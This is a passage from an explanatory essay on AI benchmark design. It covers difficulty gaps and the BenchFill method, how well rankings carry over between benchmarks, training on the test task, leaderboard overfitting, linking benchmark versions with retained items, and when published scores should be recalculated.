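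The uniform distribution is meant as a default for people with no information about their target, and the firm with records of its own cases should ignore it. The scale is also a problem because it runs from the easiest to the hardest item of each benchmark. Five evenly spaced items have a mismatch of 0.06 and a largest gap of 0.25. If we add a sixth item twice as far from the easiest as the previous hardest, the original five all fall in the lower half of the scale. The mismatch rises to 0.15 and the largest gap to 0.5, although the original items are the same. A uniform distribution therefore covers a different range of difficulty in a school exam than in a mathematics olympiad.

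Sun and colleagues measured 25 benchmarks. They used 12 open models of 1.7 to 397 billion parameters for most of them, and published results from other systems for the four agent benchmarks. They counted a mismatch or gap of at least 0.10 as large. Ten benchmarks had a large mismatch and eight had a large gap.

| Benchmark | Items | Mismatch with uniform | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
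| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| BBH, five objects | 250 | 0.099 | 0.128 |
| AMC23 | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 |
| AIME26 | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 |

HumanEval is the only benchmark over both thresholds. The counts are approximate because the typical uncertainty in a mismatch is about 0.011, and one benchmark missed the threshold by only 0.001. Six of the eight benchmarks with large gaps have 50 items or fewer. If 30 items were placed on the scale at random, the largest gap would average about 0.13, so AIME26's small number of items is enough to explain its gap. The gaps in HumanEval and the BBH logic puzzles are harder to explain by the number of items.

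### Rewriting items to fill a gap

BenchFill, Sun and colleagues' method for filling gaps, has a language model rewrite items whose difficulty is close to the middle of a gap. The 12 models' attempts at each new version give an estimate of its difficulty, and the next round starts from the versions closest to the middle of the gap. One item about 6 black rooks on an 8 × 8 chessboard became one about 7 black rooks on a 9 × 9 board, and its difficulty rose from 0.864 to 0.886.

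Adding three new items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined size of each benchmark's three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. The average reduction was 32.7%, compared with 17.5% for simpler rewriting with the same number of attempts and 35.1% for perfectly placed items. Human experts accepted all 24 final items.

Sun and colleagues then trained three models to improve near a gap. None of the three original 30-item tests showed a significant gain, but all three did after BenchFill added one item to each. Average scores on the expanded tests rose by 2.4, 3.7 and 3.4 points. Given the gains on the original tests, these figures imply that success on the added item alone rose by about 72, 84 and 100 points. The last model must have gone from never solving the added item to always solving it, while its average on the other 30 rose by 0.2 points. The extra items made the tests more sensitive.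 But a jump on one item could also mean that the model had learned one very narrow type of problem, and a single item can't show how far the improvement extends.

### Whether rankings carry over

People often accept that scores will change on new tasks but expect the systems to stay in the same order. Researchers use a rank correlation to measure how similar the orders from two tests are. It is 1 if the orders are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

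*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between six benchmarks for agents. The figures come from Exgentic, a study by Bandel and colleagues. According to *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), Exgentic compared five agent designs and five language models without customising the agents for each benchmark. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.32 put about 61% of pairs of systems in the same order, and two with a correlation of 0.85 do so for about 83%. By chance, they would agree on 50%.

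Rankings seem to carry over better between similar tasks. *AgentVQA* (2026), which introduces a test of agents that work with images, reports that its rankings had a correlation of 0.44 with those of ChartQA-Pro, 0.59 with GPQA-Diamond and 0.67 with MMMU-Pro. But its spatial planning items ranked 12 models in nearly the same order as the physical track of SpatialWorld, an interactive benchmark, with a correlation of 0.895.

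Changing the mix of difficulties can also change how models rank within one field. Sun and colleagues took eight mathematics benchmarks, kept a subset of each with more evenly spread difficulties, and compared the resulting ranking with the average over the other seven benchmarks. The mean correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while random subsets of the same size gave 0.895. More than half of the improvement came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, where the correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790.

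*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a competition for agents that help maintain industrial equipment. It compares teams' scores on 11 public scenarios with their scores on 11 hidden ones about unfamiliar types of equipment. The correlation was 0.69 for the 20 teams in the planning track but −0.13 for the 13 in the execution track. Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores carry "no signal" about hidden performance.

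Thirteen teams and 11 scenarios are too few to support that conclusion. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* gives a 95% interval of about −0.64 to 0.45 and treats the result as only suggestive. The public leader fell from the equivalent of eight scenarios out of 11 to five, but a team with a steady 60% chance of success on every scenario would have a standard error of 15 percentage points on each set, so swings of this size are unsurprising even if the teams' underlying order is stable.

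Other evidence is more reassuring. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tried to predict agents' results on eight benchmarks from a subset of the tasks, and found that predicted rankings were much more reliable than predicted scores. Researchers have also rebuilt image benchmarks with new data. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) reports that accuracy shifted on the new images but the models' relative progress largely persisted. In both cases, the new items were similar in kind to the old ones.

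The correlation also depends on which systems are included. A range from very weak to very strong systems inflates it, as happened with planning and vocabulary scores. A buyer choosing among the top five systems needs the correlation among systems of similar strength, which is usually lower and takes many more items to estimate.

### Training on the test task

Rankings can conflict because some models have had more practice at a particular kind of test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use the term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training, such as adding multiple-choice questions to the training data because the benchmark has that format. They distinguish this from leakage of the test items and do not regard it as malpractice.

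To correct for differences in earlier practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tune every model on the same task data before the test. If an older model scores 40% and a newer one 60%, but both score about 63% after this fine-tuning, then most of the 20-point lead came from earlier practice. On MMLU, newer models seemed to reach higher accuracy than older ones with the same amount of computing in their initial training. After equal fine-tuning, the researchers found that old and new models followed the same trend. Accuracy also began to rise at much smaller model sizes, so the apparently sudden emergence of the ability in large models mostly disappeared.

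In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) prepared 61 models equally for each of 24 benchmarks, and the benchmarks' rankings then agreed much better. The average Kendall correlation between rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, according to Paper Notes' summary. This correlation is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order, so average agreement rose from 76% of pairs to 88%.

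Equal fine-tuning needs suitable training data, and its results can depend on which data the evaluators choose. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a way to prepare models by reinforcement learning without a training set. The method brought the model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, closer together. Rankings on GSM8K and a variant of it already matched, and the method preserved that agreement.

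Equal preparation could also change what developers do. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, models developers as players in a game, each deciding how much to tune for a benchmark. Under current rules the game has no equilibrium, so some developer can always gain by changing its tuning. If evaluators tune every model before testing, the game has a single equilibrium under mild conditions, in which models rank by their underlying quality.

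This procedure restores a fair comparison of what models can do after the same practice. It does not undo leakage, since a model that has memorised the answers may still know them after fine-tuning. The resulting score is also not the one many buyers need. A firm that will use a model as it comes should look at the direct score, and Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping direct evaluation for that purpose. The score after equal preparation is more relevant to a firm that plans to fine-tune the model on its own work. Outside evaluators often can't run the procedure on closed models.

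### Replacing items that no longer work

An item stops separating the leading systems when all of them pass it, which evaluators call saturation, or when its answer has leaked into their training data. Esposito and Zhang argue that the useful information in an ageing benchmark is concentrated in its hardest items, because easy items are solved first and are more likely to appear in training data. Replacements have to be about as hard as the best systems can manage, so they become more expensive as systems improve. A private company bears the whole cost of new items but gets only part of the benefit, so it has a reason to spend too little on them. Esposito and Zhang recommend a protected, continually refreshed pool of items with public rules, independent oversight and some public money.

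Keeping items secret does not protect them indefinitely, because developers can learn from their scores. Allouah and Duchi simulated developers who submit thousands of random combinations of two models, see limited feedback and assemble a final system from the most promising choices. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, the final system came first on the reused items but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials, averaged over four benchmarks. The figure was 95% when the leaderboard gave task-by-task results for each submission unless an earlier one had matched or beaten it on every task. The simulated developers made 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, far more than an ordinary developer would. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development causes the same problem, and they cite a study of over 100 Kaggle competitions that found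 little severe overfitting.

Replacing items can change scores even if no system has changed. Suppose a system passes all 60 saturated items in a set of 100 and half of the other 40, for a score of 80%. If evaluators replace those 60 with 60 hard items, and the system passes a third of them, its score drops to 40%. To compare results across the two versions, evaluators need something that both versions share.

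Evaluators can keep some old items in the new version. If they fit Rasch's model separately to each version, each fit has its own zero. Suppose the retained items have an average difficulty of 1.2 on the old scale and −0.3 on the new one. Adding the difference, 1.5, to every number on the new scale puts both versions on the old scale, so a new system with an ability of 0.4 on the new scale has an ability of 1.9 on the old one. The retained items should cover the same kinds of work as the full test, since a conversion based only on geometry items might not hold for algebra.

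Retained items also have to stay hidden. If they leak, they become easier for new systems, and their average difficulty on the new scale might come out as −0.8. The evaluators would then add 2.0 instead of 1.5 and overestimate every new system's ability by half a unit. If only a few items have leaked, their difficulties will have shifted much more than those of the other items, and the evaluators can drop them from the link. But if a leak affects all the items equally, the evaluators can't distinguish it from a real change of scale.

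The other option is to run the same systems on both versions. BenchFill does this by holding the 12 models' estimated abilities fixed and estimating only the new item's difficulty. METR also produced new estimates for existing systems when it enlarged its suite. With this option, evaluators don't have to reuse old items, but they do need access to the old systems.

If two versions of a benchmark share neither items nor systems, a rise in the average score from 40% on last year's version to 55% on this year's could mean that systems improved, that the items became easier, or both. Drawing both versions at random from the same task space with the same weights would make the averages comparable, within their margins of error, even without shared items or systems, but most benchmark designers have no such space to draw from.

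### When to rescore and when to start a new measure

After any revision, evaluators have to decide what to do with the scores they already published. The right choice depends on whether they have improved their estimate of the same quantity or changed what they are measuring.

| What evaluators change | Same quantity? | What to do with old systems |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a mistake in applying the declared weights | Yes | Recalculate from the stored item results |
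| Repair a faulty item | Yes | Run them on the repaired item and update their scores |
| Draw new items from the same task space and distribution | Yes | Keep the old scores, and check the link |
| Adopt a new target mix of the same kinds of item | No | Reweight the stored results and publish them as a separate score |
| Add a kind of work that the test lacked | No | Run them on the new items and start a new series |
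| Change the tools, time limit or marking standard | No | Run them again under the new conditions |

The organisers of the industrial maintenance competition had announced that a measure of semantic match would count for 10% of each track's score. But they calculated it on a scale from 0 to 1 and everything else on a scale from 0 to 100, so it contributed at most 0.05 points. Putting it on the 0 to 100 scale would move the second-placed team into first. Rescoring is appropriate here because it gives the measure the weight that the organisers had announced.

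The same team would also win if planning and execution counted equally, instead of 40% and 60%. The organisers gave execution more weight because they considered it harder and closer to real use. Equal weights would define a different measure with a different winner, which would not make the original result a mistake.

When evaluators start a new series, they can report both the old and new scores for a period, so that readers see how much of the change comes from the new definition. Some weighting methods make this nearly impossible. Nash averaging, for instance, can change the weights whenever a new agent enters, so evaluators would have to rescore every old agent each time. If evaluators add new kinds of work after a developer has withdrawn a system, nobody can run that system on the new items, and its results remain comparable only with those of other systems on the old version.
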